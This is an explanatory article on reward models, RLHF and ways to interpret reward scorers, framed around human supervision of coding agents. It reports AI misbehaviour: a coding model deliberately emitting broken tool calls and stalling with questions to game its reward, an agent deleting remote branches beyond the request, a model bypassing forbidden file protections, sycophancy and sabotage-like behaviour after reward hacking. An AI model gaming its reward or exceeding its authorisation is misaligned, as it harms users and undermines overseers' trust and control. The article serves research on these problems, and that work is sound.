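# Inspectable reward models and human supervision of AI agents

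## From what developers want to what agents do

A reward model is a scorer that developers build to train another AI system. It gives a number to a response, or to the record of a longer piece of work, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Researchers call a scorer that gives no reasons for its number, as is usually the case, a black-box reward model. An inspectable reward model instead uses criteria and weights that people can read, check and change.

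Many of the systems that developers train in this way now take actions as well as answer questions. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for instance by running commands, browsing or sending messages. People supervise agents by approving some actions in advance, watching or interrupting others, and auditing afterwards. The reward shapes an agent's general tendencies, and supervision deals with the specific actions it takes.

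The current method of learning from human choices dates from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward function to people's choices between short segments of an agent's behaviour. People took about five hours to make 5,000 of these choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Labellers found the answers of the resulting InstructGPT models more appropriate than GPT-3's. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

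### Preference data and the score

Preference data are records of which response a person or an AI judge preferred. A typical record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one; some datasets hold ratings, full rankings or written critiques instead. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these records are not ground truth the way labels in a mathematical dataset are. Labellers work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable labellers disagree, and some favour confident answers even when they are wrong.

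To turn the records into a scorer, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one option beats another. If response A has the score rA and response B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.0)), or about 0.73, that a labeller picks A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scorer to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. For agents, the same formula can compare whole sequences of actions. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this family of methods, adds up the predicted reward at every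 step of a segment and compares the totals.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same preference probability, 0.73, as any other pair one point apart, so a score means nothing on its own.

The difference between two scores also doesn't explain why one response scored higher. Suppose a reward model adds points for accuracy to points for flattery. In one pair, both responses earn 0.2 for their friendly tone, and only A earns a further 1.0 for being correct. In another pair, both responses are wrong, but A earns 1.2 for praising the user's idea lavishly, while B earns 0.2 for being polite. In both pairs, A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.73. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) write in *From Constitutions to Control* that the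 labels, too, indicate which response is preferred "but not why".

Existing reward models show this fault on some questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as suggesting a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, so an average over all prompts could easily hide the problem.

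### How the score trains the policy

The policy is the model being trained, which chooses the outputs or actions. Reinforcement learning raises the policy's average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty is there because a reward model becomes unreliable on responses unlike those in its training data.

In the idealised solution that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. If two responses start out equally likely and score 1.2 and 0.2, they end at 73% and 27% when β is 1, and at 95% and 5% when β is 3. At the higher setting, a moderate preference among labellers becomes a nearly fixed habit in the policy. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution. Developers can also use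 best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws N candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β.

Optimising for a score makes the behaviours it favours more common, whether or not anyone intended that. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in the idealised case, an unwanted behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the weight exp(β × reward) across the starting model's responses. They then tested the direction of the effect using best-of-N sampling. A larger N increased agreement with users' errors on prompts where the reward models favoured agreement, and reduced it on the other prompts.

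Training a coding agent adds a loop in which the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to some service, a program called the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. The reward may combine many parts. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model from the software company Cursor, lists rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool calls such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The developers also watched for odd habits during training and occasionally added rewards in response. At one point the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, a small mismatch between reward and intent that showed up only in its behaviour.

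### One request and three ways to lose its meaning

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and share remote ones through a server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern match and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic attributes the deletion to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in a way the user did not intend. Anthropic does not trace the error to any stage of training, and an action like this can arise in three places.

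The reward may not match what developers want. Suppose a labeller compares two traces (records of an agent's steps) for this request. In one, the agent deletes fourteen branches and reports a tidy repository. In the other, it stops to ask whether remote branches count. A busy labeller may well prefer the finished job, and a reward model fitted to many such choices will score finishing above asking. An automatic test that checks only whether the old branches are gone has the same weakness, because it gives careful and careless deletion the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, in which the reward maps many different behaviours to one score and a gap opens between the true objective and its proxy. For coding agents, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding completion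 selects for a bias towards action.

Training may fail to produce the behavior that developers intended even when the reward looks right on every example they examined. Reward hacking means raising the reward score without doing what the developers meant the reward to encourage. A policy may do this by exploiting errors in a learned reward, satisfying only the tests it can see, manipulating the environment in which the tests run, or neglecting qualities that nobody measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling these distinct mechanisms into one rate.

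Cursor reports two cases from Composer's training. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to emit broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the negative reward. They fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This second case complicates the obvious remedy for the deleted branches, which is to reward the agent for asking which branches the user means. Developers would like it to ask, but rewarding questions indiscriminately can produce an agent that asks them to avoid the work.

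Misgeneralisation occurs when a pattern that went with good results in training carries over to cases where it is wrong, and it requires no exploit. It can happen inside the reward model, when the model relies on features that merely correlate with quality, which *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) calls reward misgeneralisation. It can also happen in the policy. Moonshot AI, a developer of open-weight models, reports excessive proactiveness in its Kimi K3 and speculates that training on long tasks is responsible. That is plausible, since an agent with nobody to consult has to settle small ambiguities alone. The same habit does harm when the ambiguity concerns a colleague's code branch.

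*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) supports the report of this behaviour but does not test its cause. In simulated continuations of real coding sessions, Kimi K3 kept bypassing file protections after the project's instructions explicitly forbade it, while two other recent models stopped entirely. Average overreach was low in all three models, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10.

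Behaviour that a model learns in one kind of task can carry over to others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to hack rewards in coding environments later showed sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations. Certain mitigations reduced this effect. After release, a model has no training reward left to raise, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a separate term, specification gaming, for exploiting flaws in the task description the model has received. This behaviour often comes from reward hacking in training.

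Finally, the user's instruction may leave the limits of the task unstated. "Clean up old branches" does not specify how old, whose, or on which machine, and earlier training cannot supply these details. Ji and colleagues measured the effect of such omissions on 69 software-operations tasks, including deleting stale branches. They varied only the wording of the instruction and kept the environment and the correct action fixed. When the instruction named a unique target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest references, which fitted several candidates, the figure was 8.6%. The agents worked in containers with no confirmation step, so this was a stress test of unattended agents, not an estimate of how often accidents happen in practice. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing only the statement of what the user consents to raised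 Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

An incomplete instruction does less damage if the agent notices the gap and asks. In runs by Ji and colleagues with the same harness and instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question 38.3% of the time and DeepSeek-v4 1.7% of the time. Differences in training are the most likely explanation, so the reward has some influence even over errors that begin with the user's wording.

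### What a readable reward can repair

An inspectable reward helps most when it doesn't match what the developers intended. If a scorer has separate weights for finishing the task, staying within the request and asking when the target is unclear, a developer can see before training if finishing outweighs everything else, and change that. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, scored responses on separate written criteria and fitted the weights to rankings from an AI judge that followed Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the judge, sycophancy received a positive weight even though the constitution discourages it. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could turn it into a penalty, though people still have to decide which weights are right.

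Inspectable reward models help only partly against reward hacking. Someone who reads the criteria can notice what they leave out, and a policy is likely to exploit those gaps to gain unearned reward, but the exploit itself shows only in the policy's behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues trained on the best responses from fixed pools of candidates, and they leave open whether stronger optimisation against a readable reward would lead to hacking. A policy can also misgeneralise from a reward whose weights are all correct. A reward can encourage an agent to ask about unstated limits in general, but it cannot contain the fact that a particular user meant only the local branches in a particular request.

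Because that fact is missing, people need to supervise the agent's actions. A person who sees the delete command before it runs, for example in a permission prompt, can refuse it without knowing whether the reward, the training or the wording produced it. Anthropic's own automated reviewer is meant to check whether the user authorised the action; it isn't enough for the action to be connected with the user's goal. But supervision deals with one action at a time and depends on the reviewer noticing the error. It also leaves the incentive in place, so the agent may well propose a similar deletion the next day.

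Developers can design a reward to be readable from the start, or they can explain an existing one afterwards. In the first approach, the policy trains on a weighted sum of parts that people can understand, such as written criteria. The weights people read are therefore the ones used in training. However, the scores come from a fallible judge, and developers cannot directly control a behaviour that none of the parts cover.

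Developers can try to explain a black-box reward model after it has been trained. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, search for written criteria that lead a language model to make the same choices as the reward model. Developers can then keep a reward model trained on a very large number of human judgements and still learn something about what it favours. But the criteria only approximate the reward model. If the policy continues to train against the original score, it also learns from whatever the criteria fail to capture, and editing the criteria does not change the reward.

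## Recovering a reward model's criteria from its judgements

To explain a reward model without access to its internals, developers give it prompts and responses, record the scores, and look for a description in words that accounts for them. It is hard to know how far to trust this description, because it can fit the scores well and still be wrong about why the model gave them.

### Searching for a rubric that predicts the scores

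Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI search for written criteria with a method they call Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). It starts with prompts that have two responses each, and the reward model's probability that one response is better than the other. It then looks for a list of scoring criteria (a rubric) that leads a language model instructed to compare responses (an LLM judge) to the same probabilities.

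In each round of the search, another language model, the proposer, writes a batch of candidate rubrics, which may use any criteria and scoring scheme. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the rubric is scored on how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then updates the proposer so that it writes high-scoring rubrics more often. Before the next round, the proposer gets a new prompt based on what worked and what failed. The judge stays fixed throughout. If it were trained too, it could learn the reward model's preferences directly and match them regardless of the rubric's wording.

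For a prompt x with responses y1 and y2, the objective is

minimise over rubrics: the average of KL( rm(y1 > y2 | x), llm(y1 > y2 | x, rubric) )

Here rm is the reward model's probability that y1 is better, and llm is the judge's probability when it has the rubric. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. If the reward model gives p and the judge gives q, the divergence is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero only when p and q are equal. If the reward model puts 55% on y1 and the judge puts 45% on it, they pick different winners, but the divergence is only 0.02 because both are nearly undecided. At 95% and 5%, it is 2.65. Pairs on which the reward model has a strong preference therefore affect the search most.

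Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two chat reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. A top-scoring rubric for the general-user model ranked relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names second, and accuracy fourth. It described the deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". According to the rubric, the reward model also tended to favour responses that accepted the user's premise and confirmed it confidently, and it could penalise a refusal to guess.

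The expert model's rubric put first delivering exactly what the user asked for, at a proportionate length and with few extras, followed by factual and technical accuracy. It penalised invented details and false claims of action, such as "email sent", and ranked a targeted question above a partial answer based on a guess. For the request to clean up old branches, the general-user rubric would probably favour the agent that deletes them, while the expert rubric would probably favour the agent that asks which ones the user means. This is an extrapolation, because both rubrics come from chat responses rather than agents' traces.

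The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, which may partly explain why their rubrics differ. The general-user rubric still points to a risk in training on such preferences, which Sodhi and colleagues liken to the excessive flattery that users met in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Sodhi and colleagues also tried ARGO on a reward model for web pages, trained on human raters' comparisons of how pages looked. The resulting rubrics gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to usability and functionality. In one example, the reward model scored the better-looking page higher even though its buttons were broken. The model may have learned the raters' choices correctly, since they were comparing appearance. It would be a mistake to use its score as a measure of the whole page, and they recommend a separate signal for functionality.

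The rubrics changed considerably during the search. For the expert model, early rubrics had many overrides, such as a cap on the total score whenever a response invented a citation. Rubrics from the middle of the search had explicit weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After step 600, the rubrics had few weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, and agreement with the reward model improved. This is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect the reward, because the best-fitting rubrics name the criteria but leave another language model to decide their relative importance.

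### What 76% agreement permits

The final rubrics for the general-user model reached about 76% accuracy on pairs the search had not used. When the researchers trained on people's original choices instead of the reward model's labels, accuracy was about 64%. They think the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, which gives the rubrics a clearer pattern to capture. They don't specify whether the 64% measures agreement with the reward model or with the people, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

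Random guessing would match half of the choices, but a judge without a rubric would probably do better, because language models, like people, already tend to favour accurate, relevant and polite answers. Sodhi and colleagues give no score for a judge without a rubric, so readers can't tell how much of the 76% comes from the rubric and how much from the judge's existing preferences.

A rubric can also describe most choices accurately but miss rare, very important ones. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 pairs contrast an agent that stays within its instructions with one that exceeds them, and the reward model always favours the second. A rubric that gets all ten pairs wrong loses one percentage point of agreement. The KL penalty gives these pairs more weight if the reward model's preference is strong, but they remain a small part of the average. Training a policy on the reward model could still make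 exceeding instructions common.

The rubric and the reward model may pick the same response for different reasons. Thorough answers are usually longer, so a rubric that rewards thoroughness can predict the choices of a reward model that responds only to length. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably prefers small classes, but the choice also fits a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet. People dismiss the alphabetical explanation without thinking about it, whereas a standard Bradley–Terry model treats every such difference as an equally plausible cause.

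When the choices are made by people, researchers can ask them to check the inferred criteria. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, with about 450 participants in each. They showed participants the preferences their model had inferred from each choice and let them correct the list. The corrections improved the model's predictions of unseen choices.

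With a reward model, researchers can instead change one property of a response, keep the rest the same and see whether the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such counterfactual tests to filter candidate explanations of a reward model. Six possible routes to reward hacking remained, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. The researchers then fine-tuned three reward models on training data built around these features. All three improved on two benchmarks of such biases and largely kept their general ability to judge responses. This is better evidence than agreement alone that the explanations had identified something the reward models used.

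### Scoring every one-word answer

A search like ARGO's depends on the response pairs that developers happen to have and on a judge to interpret the rubric. The method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) needs neither, because it uses a question with answers short enough to score exhaustively. The researchers used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which language models handle text, and can be words, parts of words, punctuation or fragments of code. There were about 128,000 answers to score for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers tested ten open reward models, most near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard.

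Two models from the same developer gave very different results. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to broken code. Christian and colleagues take this as a sign that harmlessness had more influence on the Gemma-based model's training, and helpfulness on the Llama-based model's.

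To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used about 1.8 million choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of topics from Wikipedia. The choices covered more than 7,000 topics. The researchers asked the models for the greatest "thing, person, or concept" and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. On average, τ was 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between pairs of models. The visitors were not a representative sample and also saw pictures, so some disagreement between them and the models is unsurprising.

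The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.55 means that two reward models put about 78% of topic pairs in the same order. Yet five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The 78% is not directly comparable with ARGO's 76%, because ranking topics is a different task from comparing chat responses. But the result shows that two scorers can agree on more than three-quarters of pairs and still give their highest scores to quite different things, which matters because training pushes a policy towards what scores highest.

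The most troubling scores concern groups of people. Visitors to EloEverything ranked "Black people" about 203rd, whereas the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers also searched for the two- or three-token answers that one model scored lowest. Strings containing "Jews" were among them both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. This suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group, whatever the question. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in harmlessness data, though poor documentation of the training data makes this hard to confirm.

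The wording of the question also affected how sharply the models distinguished among words. When the question was about the greatest thing, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the models individually. Labellers normally choose the better response, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, which are the differences that matter most for preventing harm.

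Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "best thing ever", this held in all ten models, but in only two after adjusting for how positive each word was. For the "worst thing ever", it held in eight models even after that adjustment. The evidence for a general bias towards common words is therefore mixed.

Some of these preferences come from the language model that developers started with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applied the same exhaustive scoring and traced differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to their pretrained models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different bases while controlling the source and quantity of preference data, so the preference data alone cannot fully explain a reward model.

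One-word answers are unlike the responses that reward models normally score. Christian and colleagues could not score every longer answer, so they used the reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring strings. Short strings that combined "LOVE" or "LIFE" with asterisks scored above 9, while the best single token had scored 4.6. Many of the longer strings they found were ungrammatical and full of emojis. A policy might never write such strings, partly because of the drift penalty in training, so their high scores justify further tests but do not show how a policy would behave.

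### Explaining the preference data

Developers can also look for the source of a reward model's bias in the choices it learned from. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses a set of choices into a short list of principles, called a constitution. The method reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model gives feedback according to written principles. The goal is to find a constitution of at most n principles that maximises agreement, the share of pairs on which a judge using the constitution makes the original choice.

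A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The procedure groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each pair, a language model then uses each remaining principle to vote for a response, or marks the principle as irrelevant. The final list contains the principles whose correct votes most outnumber their incorrect ones.

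Findeis and colleagues found that testing the principles was the most important part of the method. Without the test, agreement fell on every dataset, and was no better than chance where the labels went against the language model's existing preferences. Plausible explanations from a language model evidently need checking against other choices. But by default, the test discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data. It would discard a rule about deleting files without permission if the rule applied to only 2% of pairs, even if the rule predicted all of them correctly.

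The researchers also compared judges with and without a constitution, a comparison missing from ARGO's results. They used AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, with 65 pairs for deriving a constitution and another 65 for testing it. On the original labels, a constitution made little difference to how often GPT-4o agreed with people. When the researchers reversed every label, GPT-4o matched 27% of the labels without a constitution and 66% with one. This gain must come from the principles, since the judge's existing preferences mostly disagreed with the reversed labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so low agreement can also result from a weak judge.

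*Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that rubrics distilled from as few as 70 preference samples can rival fully trained reward models. If so few examples are enough, much of the performance probably comes from the judge's existing ability to recognize good answers. Such a rubric may be useful for scoring but capture little that is specific to a particular dataset.

Findeis and colleagues used their method to look for biases in larger datasets. On AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists matched 73% of the choices to which it applied. A principle favouring overly long responses matched 57% of relevant choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and 58% in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. These figures are correlations, so the annotators may never have consciously wanted longer answers, and several constitutions may explain the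 same choices equally well. A reward model can still learn to reward length from such data.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences, which are the ways the two responses in a pair differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response people choose. If no pair contrasts an agent that asks with one that acts, the labels cannot show which one people prefer, and collecting more pairs of the same kind won't help.

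The method converts both responses to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then represents each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model names each feature by comparing five pairs of responses in which that feature is strongly active. Another model checks the names on up to 300 further pairs, and the researchers discard names that don't predict the feature's activity. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

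Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a response's win rate by 7 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14 points. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize clarifying questions and expressions of uncertainty even when the request is ambiguous, though the dataset contains conversations, not agent tasks.

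On Community Alignment, a dataset meant to cover diverse values, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to the subject is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as left-leaning or in the centre. The feature predicts their choices correctly, but its name alone misleads readers about the reasons. A reward model might also apply the penalty to questions where sustainability is relevant.

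Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predicted people's choices using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672 and a black-box reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the black-box model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators had also written down their reasons, which provided an independent check. At least one of the four active features matched the written reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. People's accounts of their own choices are imperfect, but this check comes closer to testing reasons than measuring agreement on the winner does.

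The analysis left out questions with objectively correct answers, including maths and coding problems, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. It is therefore better suited to finding a preference for confident explanations than one for working code. For coding agents, developers would need to combine the analysis with tests of what the code or the agent did.

Gaebler and colleagues observe that work on interpretable rewards has mostly been about diagnosis, with comparatively little about steering. Sodhi and colleagues likewise leave open whether editing one of ARGO's rubrics would produce a better policy. Movva and colleagues did test a correction to the data. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and many of the winning responses were unsafe. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs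 where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the original model and 25% for guessing, and its other abilities were not measurably worse.

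## Reading a reward model from its internal features

Developers who have a reward model's weights can examine both its scores and the numbers inside the network that produce them. Developers make most reward models from language models by replacing the last step, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score.

### How a score splits into parts

As the network reads a prompt and response, it builds up a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. To get the score, it multiplies the activation at the final token by a second list of the same length, the reward direction:

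score = w · h + b

Here h is the final activation, w is the reward direction and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of h and w and adding the results. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, h and w each have 4,096 entries. People can rarely interpret a single entry, so researchers look for patterns across many entries.

A sparse autoencoder finds such patterns without labels. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths and sets all but the largest few to zero. Its decoder approximates the original activation by multiplying each feature's fixed direction by its strength and adding the results. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent a recurring pattern, often one that people can name.

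Suppose activations have only two entries, and the activation for the agent that deleted the branches is h = (2.0, 1.0). If w = (0.2, 1.1) and b = 0, the score is 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.5. Suppose an autoencoder has found two features, "finished the task" with direction (0.6, 0.8) and "went beyond the request" with direction (0.8, −0.6). The activation is then two units of the first plus one unit of the second. Taking the dot product of each direction with w gives 1.0 point per unit for finishing and −0.5 per unit for going too far. Finishing therefore adds 2.0 points and going too far subtracts 0.5, which gives the score of 1.5.

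An agent that stops to ask might activate only the first feature, at a strength of 0.5, and score 0.5. The deletion scores one point higher, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 73% preference for the deletion. The split shows that the reward model penalises going too far, but that the penalty would have to exceed 1.5 per unit for asking to score higher.

Autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly, so the contributions add up to the score only approximately. An error along the reward direction distorts the score most, and *IR³* (2026) adds a training term that keeps errors in that direction small. *SteerRM* (2026) takes autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base Llama model and attaches them to a finished reward model. It then compares two types of autoencoder to see which better preserves the reward model's behaviour during reconstruction.

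### A reward model made of features

The Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model (SARM) avoids the approximation by making the autoencoder part of the scorer. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 as it read about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because they wanted features that describe a whole passage. They then discarded every layer above the autoencoder and connected the encoder's output directly to the score:

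score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Each z is a feature's strength and each w is its weight. In the version built on the 8-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of the M = 65,536 features are active for any one response. The researchers kept the encoder frozen while training the weights and the layers below the encoder. They used the usual Bradley–Terry loss and an ordinary preference dataset, so nobody had to rate responses on separate qualities.

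To name the features, the researchers ran the finished model on RM-Bench, a separate set of preference pairs, and collected passages that activated each feature. GPT-4o then described what the passages had in common and rated their consistency from 1 to 5. One feature, which GPT-4o linked to calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.00080. Another, which it linked to harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.00088.

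Multiplying a feature's weight w by a constant c changes a response's score by (c − 1) × z × w, where z is the feature's activation, so the score stays the same wherever the feature is inactive. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses in RM-Bench, scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores barely moved. The rise follows from the arithmetic, but the stability of the other scores shows that the feature had little influence on them. The researchers did not train a policy on the edited score. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how policies respond to such edits, using 54 training runs.

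An ordinary reward model has no separate feature weights, but developers can edit its reward direction, w. *HARVE* (2026) finds directions associated with reward hacking and subtracts the part of w that lies along them. A setting called α controls how much is subtracted. A value of 1 removes that part entirely, and higher values overcorrect.

Zhang and colleagues compared SARM with ordinary reward models on RewardBench 2. The 4.3-billion-parameter version of SARM scored 73.6, against 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a strong ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion parameters. Most of this lead came from ties, one of the benchmark's six categories, in which several answers are equally good. SARM led by 7.9 points in that category and trailed by 2.9 on safety. The two versions built on a smaller Llama model scored 62.5 and 64.2, below all the ordinary open models in the comparison.

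These results show that a readable reward model can be competitive, but they don't isolate the effect of readability on the score. Doing so would require a comparison with an ordinary scorer built from the same lower layers and trained on the same data. The closest comparison in the study replaces the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, which lowers the score from 73.6 to 68.4. The pretrained features therefore help with scoring, whether or not people can read them.

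Another test suggests that explanations could be shorter. In the smaller model, reducing the number of active features from 144 to 48 lowered the benchmark score only from 62.5 to 62.0. Placing the autoencoder at layer 7 instead of layer 14 had a much larger effect, cutting the score to 36.2.

### Naming the concepts first

SARM's features are learned first and named afterwards, so they aren't guaranteed to include the ones developers care about. With a concept-bottleneck reward model, developers choose the concepts first. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten, including correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety. One part of the model predicts a response's score on each concept. Another part sets the weights based on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. The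 reward is the weighted sum of these scores.

The model learns these concepts from labels that record which of two responses is better on each. Ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so Laguna and colleagues select the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. Suppose two plausible versions of the model give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that response A is more honest. Their average, 0.5, has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.69, but each version alone has an entropy of only 0.33. The difference of 0.37 is the expected information gain, and it is high because one label would show which version is closer to the truth. If both versions give 0.5, the gain is zero. The question may have no clear answer, and another label would teach the model little.

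Over five repetitions, this method improved accuracy on the concepts faster than choosing labels at random. Accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same. The method is meant to save human effort, but GPT-4o supplied the labels in the experiment. The researchers also built the overall preferences as a weighted sum of the concept labels, so the experiment cannot show whether ten concepts are enough to explain what people want.

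The concept names are not fully reliable either. When Laguna and colleagues switched to text representations from Llama 3 8B, extra concept labels gave little or no improvement. They suspect that Llama 3 had already seen the dataset. They also cite evidence that concept bottlenecks can leak, meaning that a concept's score carries information its name does not cover. For example, a "readability" score could come to carry information about length if length helped predict the preferred response.

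### Contribution and cause in two open reward models

Developers may also want to examine reward models that were not designed to be readable. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for this and applies it to two open models based on Llama 3 8B. One, Skywork-Reward, has a single reward direction, while the other, ArmoRM, scores 19 objectives and combines them according to the prompt.

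The final activation is the sum of the initial input and what each part of the network adds to it. Both models have 32 layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Multiplying each contribution by the reward direction, a method called attribution, divides the score among the 64 parts and the initial input. The last feed-forward part was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. In Skywork-Reward, the score difference between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through, and the location varied much more from pair to pair.

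Attribution measures what a part adds directly to the score, which may differ from how much the score depends on that part. To test dependence, Nadaf used activation patching, in which the model rescores the preferred response with one part's output replaced by its output for the rejected response. The change in score measures that part's effect.

Attribution and patching ranked the parts very differently. Nadaf compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, and found an average of −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On a helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, attribution gave the last feed-forward part 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward part had an effect of 30.31 points, although attribution had given it no special importance.

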